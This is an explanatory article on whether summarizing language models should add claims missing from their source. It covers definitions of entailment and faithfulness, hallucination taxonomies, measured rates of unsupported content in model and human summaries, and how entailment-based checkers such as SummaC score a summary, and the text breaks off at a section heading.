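# Should a summarizing model ever introduce claims absent from its source?

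## What counts as a claim absent from the source?

A claim is absent from the source if it does not follow from the source, even when the claim is true. Summarizing, translating and extracting are transformation tasks, in which a person or a program produces a text that should carry over the content of a source. The source can be a text, a table, a record or a recording. A summary carries over the main content in fewer words, a translation carries over all of it in another language, and an extraction carries over chosen items, such as every date in a contract. Language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of it, now do much of this work. The common rule for these tasks is that everything in the output must follow from the source.

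The rule is older than language models. ISO's *Documentation* (1976), an international standard for writers of abstracts, defined an abstract as an accurate representation of a document "without added interpretation or criticism". NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), the American counterpart, is blunter: "Do not include information or claims not contained in the document itself." Neither body banned comment altogether. ISO expected the writer of a brief critical review to interpret and criticise, and NISO listed the "critical abstract", usually written by a subject specialist, as an uncommon type. But the ordinary abstractor was supposed to know a good deal about the field and leave that knowledge out of the abstract, and a summarizing model is in much the same position.

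A short invented source makes the cases concrete:

> The trial gave ibuprofen to 120 adults with knee pain for eight weeks. Pain scores fell in 66 of them. Two stopped early because of nausea. The company that makes the tablets paid for the study.

Suppose a model's summary includes the sentences "Pain fell in 55% of participants" and "Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug". Both are correct, but neither appears in the source. Most people would accept the first as a fair report of the source and feel that the second came from outside it. To explain that difference, we need to define what it means for a claim to follow from a source.

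### Entailment

The test applies to a claim, a single statement that can be true or false. A reader can't test "Two stopped early" without knowing which group the two belonged to and what they stopped. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) therefore start from the standalone proposition, a sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time at which it applies. Here that would be "Two of the 120 adults in the trial stopped taking ibuprofen early because of nausea".

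Strict implication is one exact test of whether a source supports a claim. A text strictly implies a claim when it is impossible for the text to be true and the claim false. The 55% claim passes, since 66/120 is necessarily 0.55. But Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, use small examples to show that strict implication is the wrong test for ordinary texts. It accepts too much, because a self-contradictory text strictly implies every claim. It also rejects inferences that everyone makes. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have come to belong to another country. "Most of the passengers survived" does not strictly imply that some died, but readers conclude it because a writer who knew that all had lived would have written "all".

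Researchers who build text-processing systems instead use a definition based on readers' judgments. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini introduced it for a 2005 competition from PASCAL, a European research network, in which programs judged pairs of short texts. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, uses a version from Dagan's later work, in which one text, T, entails another, H, when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". One pair in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) sets a text about a May 1993 shootout that killed a cardinal beside the claim that he died in 1993. He could in theory have lived into 1994, but the organisers marked the pair as entailment because near-certainty is enough. The machine version of this task, with the labels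 entailment, contradiction and neutral, is called natural language inference (NLI).

Defining entailment by what a reader would infer is "most likely true" allows too much. Anyone who reads "John entered a million-ticket raffle" will infer that John most likely lost, yet "John lost the raffle" would be a bad summary of that sentence. Korman and colleagues instead require that the reader be justified in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is probable. They also make entailment relative to a group of readers. A statement about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate entails the same statement about FeSO₄·7H₂O for chemists, but not for most other people. Whether a claim follows from a source can therefore depend on the audience. Additional text can also cancel an entailment. A story that says "the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, unless the next line is "But not really". A summarizer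 has to test each claim against the whole source because a single supporting sentence can mislead.

Bentivogli and colleagues add that a reader's background knowledge may help the text entail a claim, but must not entail it alone. A pharmacist knows that ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug before reading the ibuprofen source, so on this definition the source does not entail that claim. In the Paris case, the source does entail "There are Algerians in France", because knowing that Paris is in France does not establish the claim without the text.

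### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source entails every claim in it, and factual if every claim in it is true, whatever the source contains. In *Trust but Verify*, a survey of ways to evaluate summaries, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) also count omissions against faithfulness. It is easier to treat omissions separately, as a matter of coverage, which is the share of the source's important content that the output keeps. A summary of the ibuprofen trial that leaves out the nausea has poorer coverage, but it may contain no unsupported claims.

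Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy are separate properties. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that mistakenly says "Google was founded in 2001". An output that repeats 2001 is faithful but not factual, while one that gives the correct year, 1998, is factual but not faithful. An output that gives 1989 is neither. If the source had given the right year, an output that copied it would be both. Faithfulness can be useful even when it means repeating a known error. For example, a lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's mistakes left in.

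A summary can be unfaithful to its source in two ways. It can make a claim that the source entails is false (a contradiction) or one that the source neither entails nor contradicts (an addition). "Unsupported claim" covers both. A claim can be an addition whether or not it is true.

### The rule as a formula

How much a writer may bring to the source is a variable, and a formula makes it visible. Let D be the source, s a claim, and K the background knowledge that the rule permits. The rule allows s if

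$$D \cup K \models s$$

which means that a reader who accepts everything in D and everything in K would infer s. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use nearly the same notation to label summary sentences.

The smallest K contains only knowledge of the language: word meanings, grammar, and what people ordinarily convey by a phrase. It can also include arithmetic, since arithmetic is true whatever the source contains. Even with this K, a summary can do more than copy the source. For example, "Participants took ibuprofen for 56 days" and "Pain scores fell in more than half of the participants" both follow.

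More claims count as supported if the reader may combine the source with common knowledge. For example, a reader who knows that companies profit from selling their products can infer from the source's last sentence that the study's funder had a financial interest in its result. Hardly anyone would object to that inference, but the limits of common knowledge are unclear. Ding and colleagues give an example in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket in a news story and has won the Masters Tournament six times in the summary. Golf followers know that the winner gets a green jacket, so the summary is a paraphrase to them, but it contains new information for others. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent" because the source entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. They label a sentence "Fabricated" if neither the source nor outside knowledge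 supports it and the source does not contradict it. Both classes count as additions here, and both would be neutral in NLI.

Evaluators set K whether or not they mention it. A judge model is a language model that decides, on instructions in a prompt, whether a source supports a claim. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails each of its factual claims, and tells the judge to reject when in doubt. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), for answers that a system bases on retrieved company documents, contains the line "Common knowledge or trivially true statements should be marked as supported". The claim that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory should fail under the first prompt and might well pass under the second. Scores from the two would both go by the name of faithfulness. (Annotators and judge models disagree about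 borderline cases even under a single instruction, which is a separate problem.)

Whether claims are checked against the source alone or also against outside evidence can change which summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, using four automatic checkers that split a summary into claims and look for evidence for each. One of its five datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for general readers. When the checkers could use only the source paper, the human summaries scored 0.689 on average and the models' scored 0.741. When the checkers could also use web pages, the same human summaries scored higher than the models', as they did on the other datasets. The human writers had explained the science with background that the papers left out, and the source-only check counted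 these explanations as errors. One of the five summarizing models also did the checking, so the absolute scores should be treated with some caution, but this was true in both runs and cannot explain the reversal.

At the extreme, K contains every established fact. The formula then allows any true claim, including "Lima is the capital of Peru" in a summary of a knee-pain trial, so the rule requires only factuality. The condition from Bentivogli and colleagues, that K must not entail the claim alone, would exclude the Lima claim, but it is easy to get around. "The trial gave 120 adults a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug" meets the condition because it depends on both the source and pharmacology, yet the reader still learns the same background fact.

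The formula also fails when D and K disagree. In strict logic a contradiction implies everything, so a source that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a K that dates it to 1998 would together imply any claim. Ding and colleagues assume that the two never conflict. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, instead ask evaluators to declare a "conflict policy" stating which takes priority. In their example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked about his address answers that he is fictional and has none. The answer is an error if the passage has priority and correct if the real world does. For summaries they give the document priority, which in the formula means removing from K whatever contradicts D before drawing any inference.

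### Five claims about the ibuprofen trial

The table applies the formula, without the extra condition on K, to five sentences that a model might write about the trial.

| Claim | Relation to the source | Allowed if K is language and arithmetic? | Allowed if K is common knowledge? | Allowed if K is every established fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain fell in 55% of participants. | Entailed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
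| Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. | Addition, true | No | Depends on the reader | Yes |
| The trial was randomized. | Addition with no basis | No | No | Only if records of the trial confirm it |
| Nobody left early. | Contradiction | No | No | No |
| Ibuprofen relieves knee pain. | Addition, wider than the source | No | Depends on the reader | Only if other research establishes it |

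Even the arithmetic in the first row can go beyond the source. A model might subtract 66 from 120 and write that pain did not fall in 54 participants. The source does not establish this, because the two people who stopped early may have no final score. Calculations can also rely on outside facts without anyone noticing. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the claim also requires knowing that those three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three times refer to the theatrical editions.

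A model summarizing a drug trial can add "The trial was randomized" when the source doesn't say so, because so many drug trials are randomized. A reader without the source would have no reason to doubt it. The claim is absent from the source even if the trial did assign people at random.

The claim in the last row, "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain", is the hardest to catch because every important word in it has a counterpart in the source. But the source covers 120 adults over eight weeks and doesn't state that the drug caused the improvement. Knee pain often eases without treatment. The claim turns a result in one group into a general causal fact. Rashkin and colleagues' test is to put "According to the source" in front of the claim and ask whether the sentence is still right. "According to the source, pain fell in 55% of participants" passes, but "According to the source, ibuprofen relieves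 knee pain" fails, even if many other trials have proved the claim. This is a serious objection to the largest K, because a reader who sees the claim in a summary of this trial will think this trial found it.

A summarizer also cannot fill gaps by treating an omission as a denial. The source does not mention a control group, a set of participants who took something else for comparison, but the trial may still have had one. The source also omits the dose, the country and the participants' ages, and the trial certainly had those. "The trial had no control group" is therefore as much an addition as "The trial had a control group". The inference would be valid only if the source were complete. Liu, Gangal and colleagues stipulate that their worked example, a short news item about a company's earnings, is a complete description of the events. Few real sources are complete in that sense, and a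 four-sentence trial report plainly is not. A model can safely write "The report does not mention a control group", which is a claim about the document that anyone can check by reading it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature calls unsupported claims hallucinations and divides them into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, though older and newer papers define these terms differently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished the two by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination recombines material from the source and misrepresents it, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source does not contain.

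They illustrate both with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". The description uses words from the article, but the article does not confirm it, so the error is intrinsic. Another model dated the election to 2016. The article never gives the year, so the date is extrinsic. The date was correct, though, and the BBC journalist's one-sentence summary included it. Maynez and colleagues call such correct information a factual hallucination. They are willing to accept it where it improves the summary, which amounts to choosing a large K, but they note that researchers do not agree on this.

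In later usage, which Lamsiyah and colleagues follow, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one introduces something that a reader cannot verify from it. Only this later pair matches the distinction between contradiction and addition, because the 2020 intrinsic class also includes claims that the source merely fails to confirm. "Nobody left early" is intrinsic and "The trial was randomized" is extrinsic under both definitions. The classification of "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" differs. It is intrinsic under the 2020 definition because the model built it from the source's own material, but extrinsic under the later one because the source does not contradict it.

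*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses "extrinsic" in another sense, for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. Under this definition, the sentence about non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs is presumably not a hallucination, because it will be consistent with a model's training data, but it is still an addition in a summary of the ibuprofen trial.

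## How often do summaries contain unsupported claims, and how many of them are true?

Summarizing models add much less unsupported content than they did in 2020, and a larger share of it is probably true. Published rates of unsupported content for models and products of 2025 and 2026 range from about 3% to over 40%, but they are hard to compare because some researchers count whole summaries, others count sentences or single claims, and some give the models much harder material.

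### BBC news in 2020

Maynez and colleagues drew their distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations for a large human evaluation of news summaries. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. They picked 500 articles at random from the test set and had four systems summarize each one. Three trained annotators compared every summary, including the journalists' own, with its article. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word of it as unsupported.

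| Writer | Any unsupported content | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Unsupported but judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | Not tested |

All the figures are percentages of the 500 summaries by that writer, and one summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

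For the last column, three annotators looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google Search. A summary passed only if all three judged it factual. BertS2S, the best of the four systems, passed most often, but 73.1% of its summaries were unfaithful and only 7.8% were both unfaithful and factual, so about 11% of its unfaithful summaries passed. Some of the rest may have been true, since one doubtful annotator was enough to fail a summary, and others may have combined correct additions with one wrong detail. But many were inventions, such as the "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" who had become mayor of London in PtGen's summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith.

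The way XSum was built helps explain the journalists' 76.9%. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC story as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists put the year, the full name and the person's office in the opening sentence and may not repeat them later, so removing it left some sources without those facts. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

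### How such summaries teach a model to add

The four systems learned from over 200,000 of these pairs. Training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to the reference summary, the human-written one that serves as the right answer. If D is the article and y₁, y₂, … are the words of the reference, training lowers

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, D)$$

This sum includes every word, whether or not the article supports it. The Goldsmith article lacks the journalist's "2016", so a model can reduce its loss on that word only by getting better at guessing the year. A model that leaves the year out does worse in training than one that guesses it correctly. After enough examples, a model learns to include a year, a first name and a job title, and when a new article lacks one of these, it fills in something likely. The model that guessed "2016" also invented an MP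 called Zac Goldwin in the same sentence. It was a fifth system, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the human evaluation.

The references don't explain all the errors, though. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries misrepresented the article's own material, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems'. The systems are unlikely to have learned this error from the references, since they make it more than twice as often. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to the systems' weak understanding of whole documents. PtGen, which could copy words directly from the article, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones, so it used the article's words but combined them wrongly.

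Current general-purpose models can summarize on instruction without being trained on thousands of BBC opening sentences, so this cause presumably matters less for them.

### Sentences in 2025

Ding and colleagues published a more recent count in October 2025. Their dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. Some of the summaries came from an earlier dataset, and the rest from newer models, including GPT-5. Two graduate students labelled the sentences, and could mark one as Out-Dependent only if they found a reliable web page that supported it. Five judge models then flagged possible mistakes for the students to review.

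| Label | Relation to the source | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The source states it in equivalent terms | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | It follows, but the source does not state it | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | It follows only with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The source rules it out | About 3% |
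| Ambiguous | Different readings would get different labels | Under 1% |

The few remaining sentences state no fact. Of all the sentences, 74% were faithful and 15% were unfaithful (Fabricated or Contradicting). The fabrications are often small. In one source, five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record from 2002, and the golfer Camilo Villegas made two of them. The summary describes Villegas as "tying the record" with those two.

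The share of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 had about 6%, but another 16% of its sentences fell into the two uncertain classes, Out-Dependent and Ambiguous. Only DeepSeek-V3 had as many in those classes.

These shares give a rough idea of how many additions are true. Additions are the Fabricated and Out-Dependent sentences, 21% of the total, and the Out-Dependent ones are the true ones:

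$$\frac{9}{9 + 12} \approx 43\%$$

If contradictions count as unsupported, 38% of all unsupported sentences (9 of 24 points) were true. For GPT-5, the figure could be as high as 73% (16 of 22) if nearly all its uncertain sentences were Out-Dependent. For the best system of 2020, it was 11%.

The direction of the change is believable, but its size is not reliable. Maynez and colleagues judged one-sentence summaries of whole stories and required three annotators to agree that everything in the sentence was true, while Ding and colleagues judged sentences from summaries about five sentences long. Some Out-Dependent sentences also add very little. For example, the one about Jack Nicklaus's six Masters wins only explains what his green jackets mean.

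The share of unsupported claims that are true depends on whether one counts sentences or whole summaries. FaithBench, the earlier dataset that supplied VeriGray's documents, has 75 articles, each with summaries from ten models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, give each of the 750 summaries the worst label that most of its human annotators had chosen. They count 203 summaries as consistent with the article, 84 as containing nothing worse than "benign" additions (true, but absent from the article), 67 as questionable and 396 as containing unwanted content. Of the 547 flawed summaries, then, 84, or 15%, went wrong solely by adding true information. Under this method, a summary with two true additions and one invention counts only as an invention, while counting by sentence would include all three. The models also differ,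 but the difference in counting could by itself account for much of the gap between 15% and 38%.

FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so neither dataset gives the error rate for ordinary articles, which is probably lower.

### From sentences to whole summaries

A rate of 6% per sentence sounds low, but readers usually rely on a whole summary. If each sentence is unfaithful with probability p, independently of the others, a summary of n sentences has none with probability

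$$(1-p)^n$$

If each sentence independently has a 6% chance of being unfaithful, about 73% of five-sentence summaries (0.94⁵) would contain no unfaithful sentences, as would just over half of ten-sentence ones. For a user who also objects to GPT-5's uncertain sentences, the rate rises to 22%, and only 29% of five-sentence summaries would pass.

The 73% figure assumes that unsupported sentences occur independently, which is probably wrong. The share of clean summaries could be as high as 94% if those sentences all fell in a few summaries, and would be 70% if no summary had more than one. The 73% is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure is higher if some articles are harder to summarize than others. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, report that hallucinations in summaries of long documents are concentrated near the end.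 Making summaries longer may therefore reduce the share of clean ones by more than the formula predicts.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard that judges each summary as a whole. A classifier scores the summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard began in 2023 with fairly short articles, and by 2025 the top models were all close to the best possible score. Late that year, Vectara replaced the articles with over 7,700 new ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

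The prompt limits the model to the passage, with the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Taken literally, these instructions would forbid even "Pain fell in 55% of participants" in a summary of the ibuprofen trial, because the model has to calculate the percentage.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did best in the late 2025 results, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Several models that reason at length before answering did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. These models are now about a year old or older, so the results are of little use for choosing a current model.

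The two measurements of GPT-5 differ widely. If sentences fail independently, a rate of 10% for five-sentence summaries means that about 2% of sentences fail, a third of the rate in VeriGray. The two measurements used different articles and judging methods, and VeriGray's documents were chosen for being difficult.

On the older leaderboard, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. Xu and Mendelevitch, in a post on Vectara's blog titled *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, conclude that reasoning itself was not the main cause. They found that R1 tends to "overhelp" by adding correct information that the source does not contain. If so, much of R1's hallucination rate comes from true additions, which the prompt forbids but some readers might welcome.

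This explanation is plausible for R1, but it may not carry over to other models. Vectara also compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with its general model GPT-4o. Vectara's own detector gave a hallucination rate of 2.4% for o1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Google's FACTS method, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge models, gave 1.00% for o1 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. Which of the two models ranks worse therefore depends partly on the detector.

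Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, since high rates help it sell detectors. The post announcing the new leaderboard ends by offering its products. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the articles are not public. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Vectara, report that the open version of its detector had an average balanced accuracy of 66% over four datasets when it judged whole summaries. Guessing would give 50%. The new leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better. But even a perfect detector of this kind would not distinguish a true addition from a false one, because it compares the summary only with the article.

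### Google's AI Overviews

Benchmarks give a model one document and a careful prompt. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, draw on several web pages and cite them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

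Of the claims, 11.0% lacked support. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages conflicted on 1.4%. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of its cited pages mentioned. Another described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although the cited pages described a flyby.

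The 11.0% figure may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, even when an overview cited them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflate the rate. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Many of those claims were probably correct when Google displayed them. The researchers did not check whether the other claims missing from the cited pages were true, so their results don't show what share of the additions were errors.

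There is some evidence that claims in an overview don't fail independently. Overviews contained 13 claims on average, and if each had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported. The actual figure was 41.9%. Variation in length explains some of the difference, but failures also cluster, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

Health was the best-supported topic, with 94.8% of claims supported, but there were only 74 health overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and got a much worse result. They estimate in *Does the Citation Matter?* that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised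 keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used to check statements. Its raw figure was 47.1%, which they raised because it was stricter than people. But human coders found support for only 67% of a sample of 100 statements, so the classifier can't explain all of the difference. The questions were also much harder. They came from a benchmark of medical conversations and averaged 44 words, whereas most of the earlier study's trending queries were a few words long.

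Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with more supported statements were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.01), and those without any citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may write largely from what it learned in training, or may find citations for an answer it has already written. The accuracy score is weak evidence of whether the unsupported statements were true, because 89% of the lost points were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim.

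### Summaries that widen a scientific finding

The most common unsupported claim in a summary of research may be one that broadens a finding, as "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" does with the ibuprofen trial. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee looked for such claims in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

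The researchers looked for three signs that a summary had broadened a conclusion. It could drop the quantity or the group and describe a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It could change a result from the past tense, which ties it to one sample, to the present. Or it could turn a description into advice. One abstract reported that an operation on the veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients with severely reduced blood flow to a limb, and DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

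Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion of one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o produced one in 65 cases and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89. Across three different prompts, summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained such conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original abstracts did. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest possible reasons for this but did not test them.

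A change of tense is a crude sign that a summary goes beyond its source. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a summary says that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not result in significantly more". Many readers would accept that as a paraphrase. In one of the more serious cases, the source found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the time limit. Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately took the original text as their standard and did not assess whether the wider claim is true.

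Readers may also interpret the same general statement differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and found that their interpretations differ. Some readers can therefore take a broader claim from a summary than others do.

Experts had already summarized the 100 full articles, all medical, for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. Compared with the experts' summaries, the models' had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. The BBC journalists added claims about as often as the machines did, but they were writing the first sentence of a story, whereas the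 *Journal Watch* experts were summarizing someone else's study for doctors who might act on it.

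## How does an entailment model check a summary?

To check a summary, a program splits it into sentences or single claims and pairs each one with passages of the source. For each pair, an entailment model returns a probability for each of its three labels. The program combines the entailment probabilities into one score and accepts the summary if the score is above a threshold. Contradictions and additions both lower the score, and most checkers do not distinguish between them.

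Before researchers used entailment, they mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference. A false summary can share many of those words, and PtGen's sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.197 with faithfulness, while an NLI model's entailment probability had a correlation of 0.431. Entailment probability correlated less strongly with factuality, at 0.264.

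A correlation of 0.431 is moderate, and the score is also easy to game because entailment can measure whether a summary is faithful but not how much of the article it covers. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a summarizer that copies that sentence should score high however much it omits.

### Sentence pairs and whole articles

The NLI model in that experiment had learned from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and then had to compare each summary with a whole news article. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that such a model was nearly useless for judging individual summary sentences. They labelled 503 of them by hand and measured balanced accuracy:

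$$\text{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims rejected}\right)$$

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses. The MultiNLI model scored 51.5%.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an NLI model missing an unsupported claim. Nothing in a four-sentence document supported the last sentence of its three-sentence summary, but the model returned an entailment probability of 0.91 when it was given both texts whole. When it was given one document sentence and one summary sentence at a time, the unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04.

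SummaC concluded that NLI models need inputs about as long as their training examples. Across six datasets of news summaries, a MultiNLI model's balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. But a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built largely from factual edits to Wikipedia, scored 72.1% on both. Better training examples can apparently provide much of the benefit of splitting texts into sentences.

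### How SummaC turns sentence pairs into a score

SummaC splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N. The NLI model scores every combination, which fills a matrix with M rows and N columns. The entry X_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. In the simpler version, the score of the summary is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} X_{ij}$$

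Each summary sentence gets the entailment score from the source sentence that best supports it, and the summary's score is the mean of these maximum scores. In Laban and colleagues' example, the three maximum scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would score 0.985.

A maximum depends on a single entry, so one wrongly high probability among fifty source sentences is enough to pass a false claim. The learned version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It sorts the M scores for summary sentence j into 50 equal bins, from 0–0.02 up to 0.98–1, and combines the counts with learned weights:

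$$c_j = \sum_{h=1}^{50} w_h\, n_{hj}$$

Here n_hj is the number of source sentences whose score falls in bin h, and w_h is the weight of that bin. The summary's score is the mean of the c_j. Because there are so few weights, 10,000 artificial examples were enough to train them. The learned version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on the six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 69.4% for the best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers.

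### The ibuprofen summary

Suppose a model summarizes the ibuprofen trial in three sentences: "The maker of the tablets funded the study. Pain fell in 55% of participants. The trial was randomized." The source supports only the first two. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Source sentence | Maker funded the study | Pain fell in 55% | Trial was randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial gave ibuprofen to 120 adults with knee pain for eight weeks. | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
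| Pain scores fell in 66 of them. | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Two stopped early because of nausea. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The company that makes the tablets paid for the study. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Maximum** | **0.97** | **0.17** | **0.21** |

The mean of the maxima is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the summary. The 55% claim is correct, but it fails because the method compares it with one source sentence at a time. The claim depends on two sentences, one giving the number of participants and the other the number who improved. Neither entails the claim alone, so even a perfect NLI model should return a low probability for each.

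If the 55% claim had scored 0.95, as it should have, the mean would have risen to 0.71 and the summary would have passed, even though randomization isn't in the source. Because the score is an average, one invented sentence among ten can lower it by at most 0.1. Using the lowest sentence score instead would fix this, but then one mistake by the NLI model would make a good summary fail. If the model independently classifies each supported sentence correctly 90% of the time, only 35% of faithful ten-sentence summaries (0.9¹⁰) would pass.

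Laban and colleagues also tried larger source passages. Two-sentence blocks would put both halves of the 55% claim together, leaving the model to do the division. But the blocks do not overlap, so one extra sentence at the top of the source would separate the halves again. On the six datasets, two-sentence blocks raised the learned version's accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

### What the models learn from

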